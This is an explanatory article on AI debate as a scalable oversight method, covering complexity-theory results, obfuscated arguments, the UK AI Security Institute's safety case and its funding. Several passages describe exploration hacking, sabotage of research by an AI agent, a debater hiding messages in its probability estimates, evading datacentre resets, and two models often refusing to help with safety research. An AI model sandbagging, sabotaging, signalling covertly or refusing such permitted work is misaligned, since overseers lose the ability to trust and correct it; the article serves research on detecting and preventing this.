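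The trained model was closely related to a Google product, but the study was a research experiment. Kenton and colleagues didn't report that Google had released the model or used the method on any other version of Gemini. They listed several obstacles to wider use. Debate took more training steps and made the software more complicated, and they didn't know whether it would work on tasks without a checkable answer, the kind debate is meant for.

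Shah's interview suggests another obstacle. A new Gemini model has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and improving one often makes others worse unexpectedly. As a result, he said, the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. A method that slows down training and needs careful balancing to work at all would have to compete with other safety changes. Google could have adopted it without saying so, since AI companies publish little about how they train their products, but the public evidence covers only the experiment.

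## Has theory solved the problem OpenAI found?

Theory has solved the problem only in part. Under debate rules published in 2025, a liar gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find. But the rules reject some true claims, and nobody knows how many. In October 2026, researchers proved that debate can't do much better if the debaters break arguments down in the same way and can learn about human judgment only by asking.

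### What can a fast but limited judge check?

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A problem counts as manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the time instead doubles with every extra symbol, it is exponential, and even a fairly short question can take longer than anyone could wait. In the theory of debate, the judge is a computer that calculates perfectly but is limited to polynomial time, so it can't do long searches.

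Such a judge can check answers that it could never find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition in a long list of logical conditions. Trying every combination takes exponential time, but the judge can quickly check a working combination that somebody else supplies.

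Convincing the judge that no combination works is harder, because there is no example to show, but an opponent can help. If Alice says that no combination works, Bob can win by producing one. With unlimited computing power, Bob will always produce one if it exists, so if he doesn't, the judge can conclude that Alice is right.

Each further exchange of arguments lets the judge settle harder problems. With a polynomial number of exchanges, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues proved this in their 2018 proposal, although computer scientists had studied the same kind of contest under another name since at least 1981.

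*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof, which works by halving, in a footnote. Suppose Alice says that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes". She states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If her answer is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, and after about 40 rounds a single step is left, which the judge checks.

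The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge can settle a calculation made up of *m* simple logical operations by reading log₂(*m*) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at Bob's choice and three of Alice's results. For a trillion operations, that is about 43 bits. The researchers also mention a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, which is roughly the minimum for any question of that length whose answer depends on every bit. Harder questions can take several times as many.

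A single AI can also convince a limited judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, if the problem has a precise mathematical definition and the judge asks the right questions. Human judgment has no such definition. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but nobody can inspect the rule that produces the answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that the single-AI result fails when a computation depends on a "black box" like this, while the debate result still holds. This is the main theoretical reason to have two debaters.

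### The flaw that unlimited debaters hid

In the halving game, Bob has to say which half of the computation contains the mistake. To find out, he may have to run half a trillion steps himself, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE the number of steps is exponential. The 2018 proof avoided this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

This assumption also makes obfuscated arguments impossible. In Barnes and Christiano's RSA-2048 example, a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor the number and point to the false claim. Li and colleagues write that, in general, finding the flawed part of an argument can take far more computation than creating the argument.

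OpenAI's later work made the theory look even better. Cross-examination, which the team introduced to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity, extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. But this result also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so it did not predict the problem Barnes soon found in the physics debates.

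Real AI systems are far less powerful than this. Lechner and colleagues argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems much easier than those in PSPACE. They expect its advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned about the world. The PSPACE result is best understood as a limit on what debate could do with ideal debaters.

### Doubly-efficient debate

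*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave the first proof that debate could work when the honest debater has limited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing power, even if the dishonest debater's is unlimited.

Their example is an AI that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

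In the new protocol, Alice writes out her complete reasoning, one step at a time. Bob checks it and can stop the debate at any step he thinks is wrong. The judge then examines only that step. If Bob never objects, Alice's answer stands.

If the task takes *T* steps, each honest debater needs computing time on the order of *T* log *T*, which is only somewhat more than doing the task takes. The number of human judgments stays constant regardless of the contract's length.

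However, a constant number can still be large. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so the full version treats each human judgment as random. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge has to collect enough human answers to see who is closer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version with its constants. The judge needs 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150 times a number *K* that measures how strongly the final result depends on small errors along the way. Even if *K* is only 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, and a real system might need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

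The main assumption is that Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Obfuscated arguments aren't a threat under this assumption, because Alice writes out every step and Bob can check them all, so he has nothing left to search for.

Writing everything down gives up much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal, in which a debate could settle a huge argument by following one branch. For example, to defend a change to a computer program, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works. Barnes and Christiano had also noted that a judge model can check a fully written-out argument without a debate. The 2023 result shows how to do this with few human judgments, but it works only for arguments that can be written out in full, which had worried OpenAI least.

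### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving announced rules meant to bring back the single branch. Under them, Alice is the "prover" and Bob is the "estimator", who no longer has to know where a flaw is.

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
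4. This subclaim becomes the new claim, and they start again.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice scores points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance, Alice said that was too low, and his estimates for the subclaims in the next round imply 80%. Alice was right about the direction, so she gains the difference, 0.5, times the stakes for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said 30% was too high, she would have lost those points. In the last round, the human verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes grow by a fixed ratio, *r*, each round.

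In an obfuscated argument, Alice might present ten subclaims when both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Under the old rules, Bob had to guess which one, but now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

### Why the stakes have to grow

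Bob can also be the liar. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that requires 20 subclaims to be true, and they all are. Bob says the main claim is certainly false because exactly one of the subclaims is false. He says he doesn't know which one, so each has a 95% chance of being true.

Bob's estimates are consistent, so Alice can't score yet. She can pick any subclaim and show that it is true, but Bob's estimate for it was off by only 0.05, so he is penalized very little for a complete lie about the main claim.

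The growing stakes are meant to correct this. For Bob to lose as many points for an error of 0.05 as for an error of 1 in the round before, the stakes must be at least 1/0.05 = 20 times as high. If they begin at 20 points, they rise to 400 and then 8,000. Bob then loses 400 points for an error of 0.05 in the third round, the same as for a complete lie in the second. Brown-Cohen and Irving's general rule is that *r* has to be at least 1/ε if errors smaller than ε must not change the outcome.

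The choice of *r* therefore limits how delicate Alice's arguments can be. If her claim depended on 100 subclaims instead of 20, Bob could hide his lie in errors of 0.01, and a ratio of 20 wouldn't be enough to punish him.

The drawback of a higher ratio is that the early rounds matter very little compared with the last. With a ratio of 20, the stakes after five increases are 3.2 million times the first, so training would need roughly that many debates to get a useful signal. With a ratio of 4, it would need about 1,000.

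### Completeness, soundness and stability

Theorists want a protocol like this to have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice with a true claim can win no matter what Bob does. *Soundness* means that a dishonest Alice can't do well, because some Bob can beat her without needing far more computing power than she has.

Prover-estimator debate is complete only if Alice's argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly affect the main claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, measure stability with a number, ρ. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the main claim has at most a ρε probability of coming out wrong.

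For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. To deny the claim, someone would have to say that at least a sixth of all the studies are wrong. That is an error rate of 25% among the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In the argument with 20 essential subclaims, an error rate of 5% is enough to deny the conclusion, so ρ is 20. The stakes in the 2026 version grow by a factor of ρ each round.

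Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim she uses. Soundness requires neither condition. If Alice can make only an unstable argument for a true claim, the judge will reject the claim, but false claims don't become easier to defend. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, and the UK AI Security Institute's plan for a debate-based safety case relies partly on results of this kind.

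An important limit of the soundness proof is that it shows a good enough Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. The proof uses a procedure that starts with a Bob who guesses blindly and repeatedly corrects his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, she no longer can. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

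The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Bob needs effort comparable to Alice's, but this is true only if each claim has very few subclaims. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a lie on some of them.

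The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, and the proof didn't work. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found the error, fixed it, and became coauthors of the corrected paper in July 2026. By contrast, the 2023 researchers had written the main theorem about random human judgments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

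### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had found the problem at OpenAI, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement. She wrote that the technical work had really impressed her, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 version still has "Avoiding Obfuscation" in its title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

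Barnes argued that the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Soundness is easier, because a judge can always be safe from obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The new rules don't help the judge accept the honest arguments in the examples she and Christiano described in 2020, because the rules exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

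The authors didn't really dispute this. They said in their announcement that the paper presents one route to stable arguments but doesn't settle whether most questions have them. Irving replied to Barnes that he agreed.

Jacob Pfau of AISI, who wasn't an author, disagreed more strongly. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments threaten only completeness, and he thought the result should be significant news to those people.

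Pfau has a point, because in 2020 it wasn't clear that any rules could stop the liar without making the debaters write everything out. But Barnes's question matters more for anyone who wants to use debate. A judge who rejects every claim is also perfectly sound, and prover-estimator debate improves on that judge only to the extent that true claims have stable arguments. We can't learn how many do from a theorem about the protocol.

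Brown-Cohen and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. They argue that we should distrust delicate arguments built from human judgments anyway. If an argument needs 100 independent judgments and each is 99% reliable, they will all be right only 37% of the time. They hope that the arguments that do need every step are mostly mathematical. Debaters could then prove those parts in Lean and use debate for the rest.

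Stable arguments also exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can be right despite a few mistakes. But a judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving list this as an open problem. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more separate lines of evidence, but she also thought it was easy to find cases where this wouldn't work. One was Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate by itself and may produce a correct translation without having any short argument for it.

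Pfau suggested a way to measure how common such cases are. The debaters see a textbook proof, and the judge, who doesn't, has to decide whether it uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which approach is more natural. This is a good test because it isn't obvious what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

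Other readers questioned the theory's assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two copies of the same model or two similar models, and that the result wouldn't hold if Alice were much stronger. Another pointed out that if human judges are biased in a consistent way, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit the bias. Irving called this a big issue and said his team would try to get more people to work on it.

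### A simpler protocol and a proof of its limits

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who had corrected the 2025 theorem, published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without any probability estimates from Bob.

Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

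Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption. If she says 66 do, but there is no majority, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If she says only 50 do, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too delicate to trust.

Bob has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the papers, so that he can pick the ones that matter most with the right probabilities, but he never has to know whether a paper is sound. In a debate with *d* rounds, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

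Even this low chance is much better than the alternative. With 99 subclaims per round and five rounds, the whole argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in one debate, so about 3,100 debates give him a 95% chance.

The new protocol also has stronger guarantees. It works on every question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob has to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though nobody seems to have tried it yet.

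They also proved that no protocol in this framework can do much better. If a protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking, it needs on the order of ρ*ᵈ* questions to find the flaw reliably, even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see Alice's whole argument.

Barnes and Christiano had come close to this distinction with their two 1,000-step arguments. On the new scale, ρ is 1,000 for the argument that a single mistake can ruin and 10 for the argument that fails only if there are 100 mistakes. The 2026 proof shows that better debate rules can't make the first kind as easy to check as the second.

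The proof doesn't rule out every solution. Debaters might find a stable argument for the same conclusion, or a future protocol might use information about human judgment beyond the answers people give. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind a person's judgment, but they suggest that a weaker assumption about that judgment might be enough.

Chen and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction three months earlier, using a different approach. They disliked debate's assumptions that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful, so they tried to do without the second debater. They found this impossible for computations in general, but possible for those that give the same result even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. If the result holds when 5% of the answers are wrong, the judge needs on the order of 20 spot checks, ignoring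 constant factors. They suggest making ordinary tasks robust in this way by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

So an argument robust enough for debate to work well may not need a debate. But the two results apply to slightly different settings, because the MIT protocol requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while in a debate Alice can develop her argument as she goes.

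### Could the debaters learn to play well?

All of these results concern whether honest play wins, and they mostly assume that training will produce it. Lechner and colleagues examined this assumption in November 2026. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance what will convince the judge. They see a series of questions, and after each one they learn the judge's verdict but not the correct answer.

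In one of their examples, Alice can use either of two arguments to answer a single yes-or-no question. If she uses the strong one, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the weak one, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob names. Alice starts by choosing an answer and an argument at random, and changes them only when she loses.

Suppose Bob cares only about how often he loses in the worst case. Against an Alice who is right and uses the strong argument, he loses every time whatever he does, so by this measure all his strategies are equally bad, including always agreeing with her. There is a one in four chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and if Bob always agrees with her, she will win forever.

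Penalising Bob only for the debates he could have won fixes this example. But the researchers constructed another example in which opponents scored this way can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore training cooperative debaters. Both examples are artificial, so they show that competition can slow learning but not that it usually does.

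The results on mistaken judges are more worrying. A few wrong labels in ordinary machine learning of this type add a similar number of mistakes, but wrong verdicts in debate can multiply the number of mistakes. Suppose a learner would make 10 mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary learner would make about 140 mistakes and the debaters could make 1,000. Every experiment with people has found that real judges are wrong much more often than most of this theory allows.

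### Harms that remain when a debater is honest

Debate might not be safe even if every verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues studied a debater that defends the correct answer and wins, but chooses among the winning arguments for its own reasons. For example, an AI that must show that a bridge is unsafe could pick the evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, an issue nobody had asked about.

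Researchers worked out how a debater could send the judge a hidden message in doubly-efficient debate. The debater, Alice, states a probability at every step. She can move each one up or down by an amount too small for her opponent, Bob, to challenge, and use the directions to encode the message. Each step reveals almost nothing, but over a long debate the judge could get enough information to work out the whole message.

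As a partial fix, Bob can also challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who keeps shifting her estimates by enough wins less than 1% of the time. Smaller shifts still go undetected, and Bob has to look at four times as many steps to catch a shift half as large.

This measures how much the judge could learn, which isn't necessarily harmful. A judge may be glad to hear about the maintenance, for example. The danger is that an AI could use thousands of accurate debates to influence what people believe about other things, which a guarantee about verdicts doesn't rule out.

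### Where do the theorists work?

| Result | Source | Date | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | November 2023 | Google DeepMind |
| Prover-estimator debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | June 2025, corrected July 2026 | Google DeepMind and AISI; UC Berkeley and UT Austin joined for the correction |
| How little the judge must read | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | February 2026 | Google DeepMind, AISI, University of Haifa, Rutgers University |
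| Checking without a second debater | Chen and colleagues | July 2026 | MIT |
| Hidden messages in honest debates | Holland and colleagues | September 2026 | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency |
| Protocol with a matching limit | Li and colleagues | October 2026 | UT Austin, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind |
| Learning through debate | Lechner and colleagues | November 2026 | Vector Institute, CORAL, McMaster University, York University |

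The theory has clearly spread to universities, but only recently. The 2023 paper had three authors, all at Google DeepMind. The original version of the prover-estimator paper listed only DeepMind and AISI, where Irving had moved. The corrected version lists him at an organisation called Resolution and notes that he did the work at AISI. Brown-Cohen, of DeepMind, is an author on four of the seven papers. The three papers with no author from DeepMind or AISI all date from July 2026 or later.

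Governments and philanthropy fund much of the newer work. A grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports Jiawei Li, and an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation supports Xun. The Australian government funded the CSIRO study, which the researchers carried out with the country's AI Safety Institute.

Lechner and colleagues list support from Canadian public funders and the companies that sponsor the Vector Institute. OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models through a programme for academics. One of the four researchers, Vinayak Pathak, has support from Coefficient Giving and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body separate from AISI.

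## What did the UK AI Security Institute add?

AISI made debate part of a government research programme and spelled out what a developer would have to prove before relying on it. It also helped raise £27 million for alignment research, though it isn't clear how much of that went to debate. AISI doesn't seem to have published any debate experiments with people, and the researchers who led its work on debate left in 2026.

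### How debate reached AISI

Irving left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, announced the appointment in *Third progress report*, and Irving started work in April 2024. His account of the move doesn't suggest that he was trying to keep debate going. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled expecting to set technical safety research aside and advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later decided that this had been "a bad take" and that independent researchers could do much more than he had realised.

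Irving spent most of his early time at AISI on safety cases. By May 2025 the institute also had an alignment team. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described it as a new team that would write safety cases and fund other people's research.

According to UK AISI's *Research Agenda*, the team's first focus was using scalable oversight to train honest systems. It chose honesty because many of the ways an AI could do great harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. The team thought honesty was easier to define and check than most other goals. Its main example of how to train for honesty was debate, which it wanted to "dramatically scale up" research on.

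The safety case was partly a way to divide up the work. The team would write down the argument a developer might want to make, look for gaps, and try to restate each one as a problem specialists could solve. A complexity theorist could then work on obfuscated arguments without knowing how to train a language model. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

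### What would the safety case have to prove?

Buhl and colleagues imagined an AI company that uses an AI agent to do AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that might have taken people a week or two to produce. They then reset the datacentre.

The main danger in this example is sabotage. The agent might fake data or hide a bug in its code, and the company might rely on the false result when it builds its next system. To argue that this won't happen, the developer has to defend four claims:

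1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. The agent stays that accurate while the company is using it.
4. The remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

Earlier sketches of safety cases for AI had mostly argued that a system was too weak to do serious harm, or that its developer's restrictions would stop it. This was the first detailed sketch to argue that a system wouldn't try to do harm, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training instead of test results, so problems with the theory matter a great deal.

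### Has the agent learned to play well?

Developers can see when further training stops improving an agent's results, but it's harder to tell whether the agent has found the best strategies, is stuck on worse ones, or is deliberately underperforming.

An agent that understands its training might avoid a strategy so that training can't reward it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The judge would then see two apparently skilled debaters, neither of whom mentions an important flaw.

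Buhl and colleagues suggested several ways to check whether a debater is holding back in training. One is to freeze Alice, the debater who makes the claims, and keep training Bob to beat her. If Bob can't reduce her score much, she probably wasn't holding back. Another is to measure how much a trusted model improves when it makes many attempts and keeps the best one. An untrusted model that improves less than that from training may be avoiding good strategies.

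These were early ideas. The researchers said they didn't know how to get a reliable guarantee, and they called this a major gap. Even their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle was "mostly a hunch", and they left the space for evidence in their diagram blank.

They also had little evidence that ordinary training can find the best strategies in a reasonable time. The result they cited applies to games small enough that every strategy fits in a table, which is impossible for arguments in English.

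### Does playing well mean being right?

Because people can't check some of the agent's answers, Buhl and colleagues compared debate with a hypothetical process that writes out every possible argument and reply and asks a judge about every branch. This process would be far too large to run, but a developer could try to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that the full process is usually right.

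Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, and the sketch dealt with them by relying on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. That method required the agent's arguments to be stable enough to survive small errors, and Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to show that arguments about AI research would be that stable.

The second part could fail even if the debaters explore every branch. A good researcher may know from experience that a project is promising without being able to defend this step by step. Debaters could also exploit ambiguous words, since prover-estimator debate lacks OpenAI's cross-examination rule. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a UK AISI list of problems for outside researchers, includes finding rules that bring back cross-examination and direct counterarguments but not obfuscated arguments.

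In the sketch, a model imitates human judges during training, so the developer must also show that people judge well and that the model copies them accurately. A capable judge model might even help the debater it is supposed to judge.

Trial debates with people would provide some of this evidence. Buhl and colleagues cited the NYU experiments and Khan and colleagues' study as evidence that debate can help when debaters have information the judge lacks. But they noted that most experiments had used the QuALITY stories and simple rules, and expected good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure.

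### Why isn't a low error rate enough?

An agent might behave differently after training, either because it meets new situations or because it was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose that the developer never stop training the agent. The developer would use debates to evaluate everything the agent does and retrain it on the results. A separate version of the model would also debate whether each finished paper contains false claims. The developer would repeat this debate several times and use the paper only if it passed every time.

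Suppose all this works and the agent is right 99.9% of the time. If it takes 10,000 actions in one run, it still makes about ten mistakes. An honest agent's mistakes would be scattered through the work, and most would do little harm. A saboteur with the same error rate could make all ten on the experiment that decides whether the next model is safe.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is real for this kind of theory. UK AISI pointed out that standard learning theory treats the failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced system might be able to choose them.

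Buhl and colleagues dealt with this by treating every mistake as deliberate and as harmful as possible, then asking how many bad actions the agent would need for successful sabotage. Ten are probably too few if it needs 50, but 99.9% accuracy isn't safe if it needs only three. The sketch doesn't give a figure, so a developer would have to work one out by going through possible attacks with experts.

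Mistakes could also add up across runs. Ten in each of 20 runs would make 200, so the developers reset the datacentre each time. But an agent might find a way around the reset. Copies of the same model might also pursue the same plan without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do.

The sketch includes a rough formula for the total harm compared with a perfectly aligned system. If *h* is the most harm that one decision can do, *k* is the delay before retraining, *T* is the number of decisions and *ε* is the error rate that remains after debate training, the harm is at most on the order of

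*hk*√*T* + *hεT*

The first term covers mistakes made before retraining catches up. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, and faster retraining reduces it. The second term covers mistakes that debate doesn't correct. It doubles whenever the number of decisions doubles, and retraining more often doesn't reduce it. To limit the harm from these mistakes, the developer can only improve the debates or make sure that no single decision matters much.

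This rules out the most dangerous uses, where one mistake might be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues accepted that their argument probably wouldn't cover the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hoped companies could use earlier systems under these restrictions to do safety research before more dangerous ones arrive. They also suggested using debate to check several possible actions before the agent takes any of them, but they were far from confident that this would work.

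Debate might also miss statements that are true but misleading. AISI therefore wants researchers to develop "unexploitable search", which would make a model choose randomly among equally good answers so that it can't pick the one that serves a hidden aim. Such a method would have to prevent problems such as the hidden messages that Holland and colleagues later studied.

### What if the judges share a bias?

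Random mistakes by judges should mostly cancel out over many training debates, but mistakes that judges share won't, and a debater can learn to steer the argument towards them.

AISI's proposal assumes that people are wrong about a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. The debate rules must detect whether mistakes on a share that small could reverse the result. If they could, the debate's result should be "uncertain". UK AISI's *Debate Sequence* includes a separate post on the idea, "Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight".

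For example, suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions about research, and a debater defends an experiment with an argument that depends entirely on one strange question about statistics. Such questions make up much less than 1% of the ordinary mix, so people could be wrong about all of them, and the judge's answer shouldn't settle the debate. An argument supported by many different kinds of question would be safer, because people would have to be wrong about far more than 1% of questions to overturn it.

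The method is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know what people's biases are. But the developer does need to know roughly how often people are wrong on a particular mix of questions. If debates about advanced research mostly end in questions unlike those in the mix, the honest result will usually be "uncertain", and the method won't be very useful.

AISI has also suggested letting a debater block questions on which people are likely to be biased. It still listed bias as an open problem when it invited outside researchers to work on it.

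One reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could separate systematic errors from other errors, since almost any mistake looks systematic in a detailed enough model of human judgment. The same reader didn't expect debate to work but was glad that many of the agenda's research problems would be worth solving anyway. Exploration hacking seems to be one such problem, since it could undermine almost any method that trains models with rewards. So AISI's work on debate could be useful even if nobody ever trains a system with debate.

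### Who got the money?

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025), a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients could also get computing power and advice from AISI's alignment team.

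Some of the money came from outside the British government. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists Canadian and Australian government bodies, several philanthropic funders, and four large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It doesn't list Google. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

In the call for proposals, the section on complexity theory began with ten problems about debate rules, and another section invited researchers to test oversight methods with human participants. AISI explained that the list of debate questions was long because of what its own team had worked on, not because debate was more important than other subjects.

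The announcement of the grants doesn't say how many concern debate or human judges. It describes three projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.
- Researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

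Universities have described other grants. Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* mentions a mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems and a study of the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to economists there and at Northwestern University for work on interactions between people and AI.

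None of these six descriptions mentions debate. LawZero's project comes closest, since one part of the system checks another, but the two parts don't argue for competing answers in front of a judge. The Stanford study of preferences and the Toulouse project involve people, but apparently not as judges of debates. These six aren't a random sample of the 60, so some of the others may well involve debate. But they do show that a fund run by a team focused on debate paid for a much wider range of research.

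It's also unclear how long this support will last. In February 2026, AISI said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Does the DeepMind partnership cover debate?

AISI and DeepMind signed a research agreement in December 2025. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, named three main subjects for DeepMind:

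- monitoring the reasoning that AI systems write out before they answer;
- the social and emotional effects of AI;
- the effects of AI on the economy.

Debate isn't one of them. The agreement also provides for broader joint safety research and gives AISI access to some of DeepMind's models, data and ideas, so it permits work on debate but doesn't require it.

Researchers at DeepMind and AISI were already working on debate together before the agreement, and had announced prover-estimator debate six months earlier. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their result on how little of a debate the judge has to read. Two of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind and two at AISI. Three of these four, including Irving, had already worked on debate theory together at DeepMind. The collaboration therefore seems to have come more from Irving's ties to former colleagues than from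 the formal partnership.

### Is debate still a priority at AISI?

In 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving AISI to move back to California for family reasons, but would stay on as an adviser and start a nonprofit. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to form an organisation called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. Its founders include Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, all from AISI, and they expected more of the alignment team to follow.

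Debate is only a small part of Resolution's plans. It is one method of scalable oversight, which is one of several areas the founders might pursue. They don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they want to try many at once. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first.

The founders also want to combine debate with research on how models learn. They call debate useless if honest play is the best strategy but training can't find it in practice. The first claim of the safety case had the same gap, which Timaeus's work might help close.

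AISI doesn't seem to have announced that it is dropping debate, but its more recent alignment work looks quite different. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. The debate safety case addressed much the same danger, but it depends on training methods that nobody has yet made work, while tests of finished models can be useful right away.

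AISI's latest theoretical result on debate seems to be the February 2026 paper. Since then, AISI has lost at least three people who worked on its alignment research, and it hasn't promised another round of the fund. It could still hire new researchers or continue the work through its grants, but debate no longer seems central to its alignment work.

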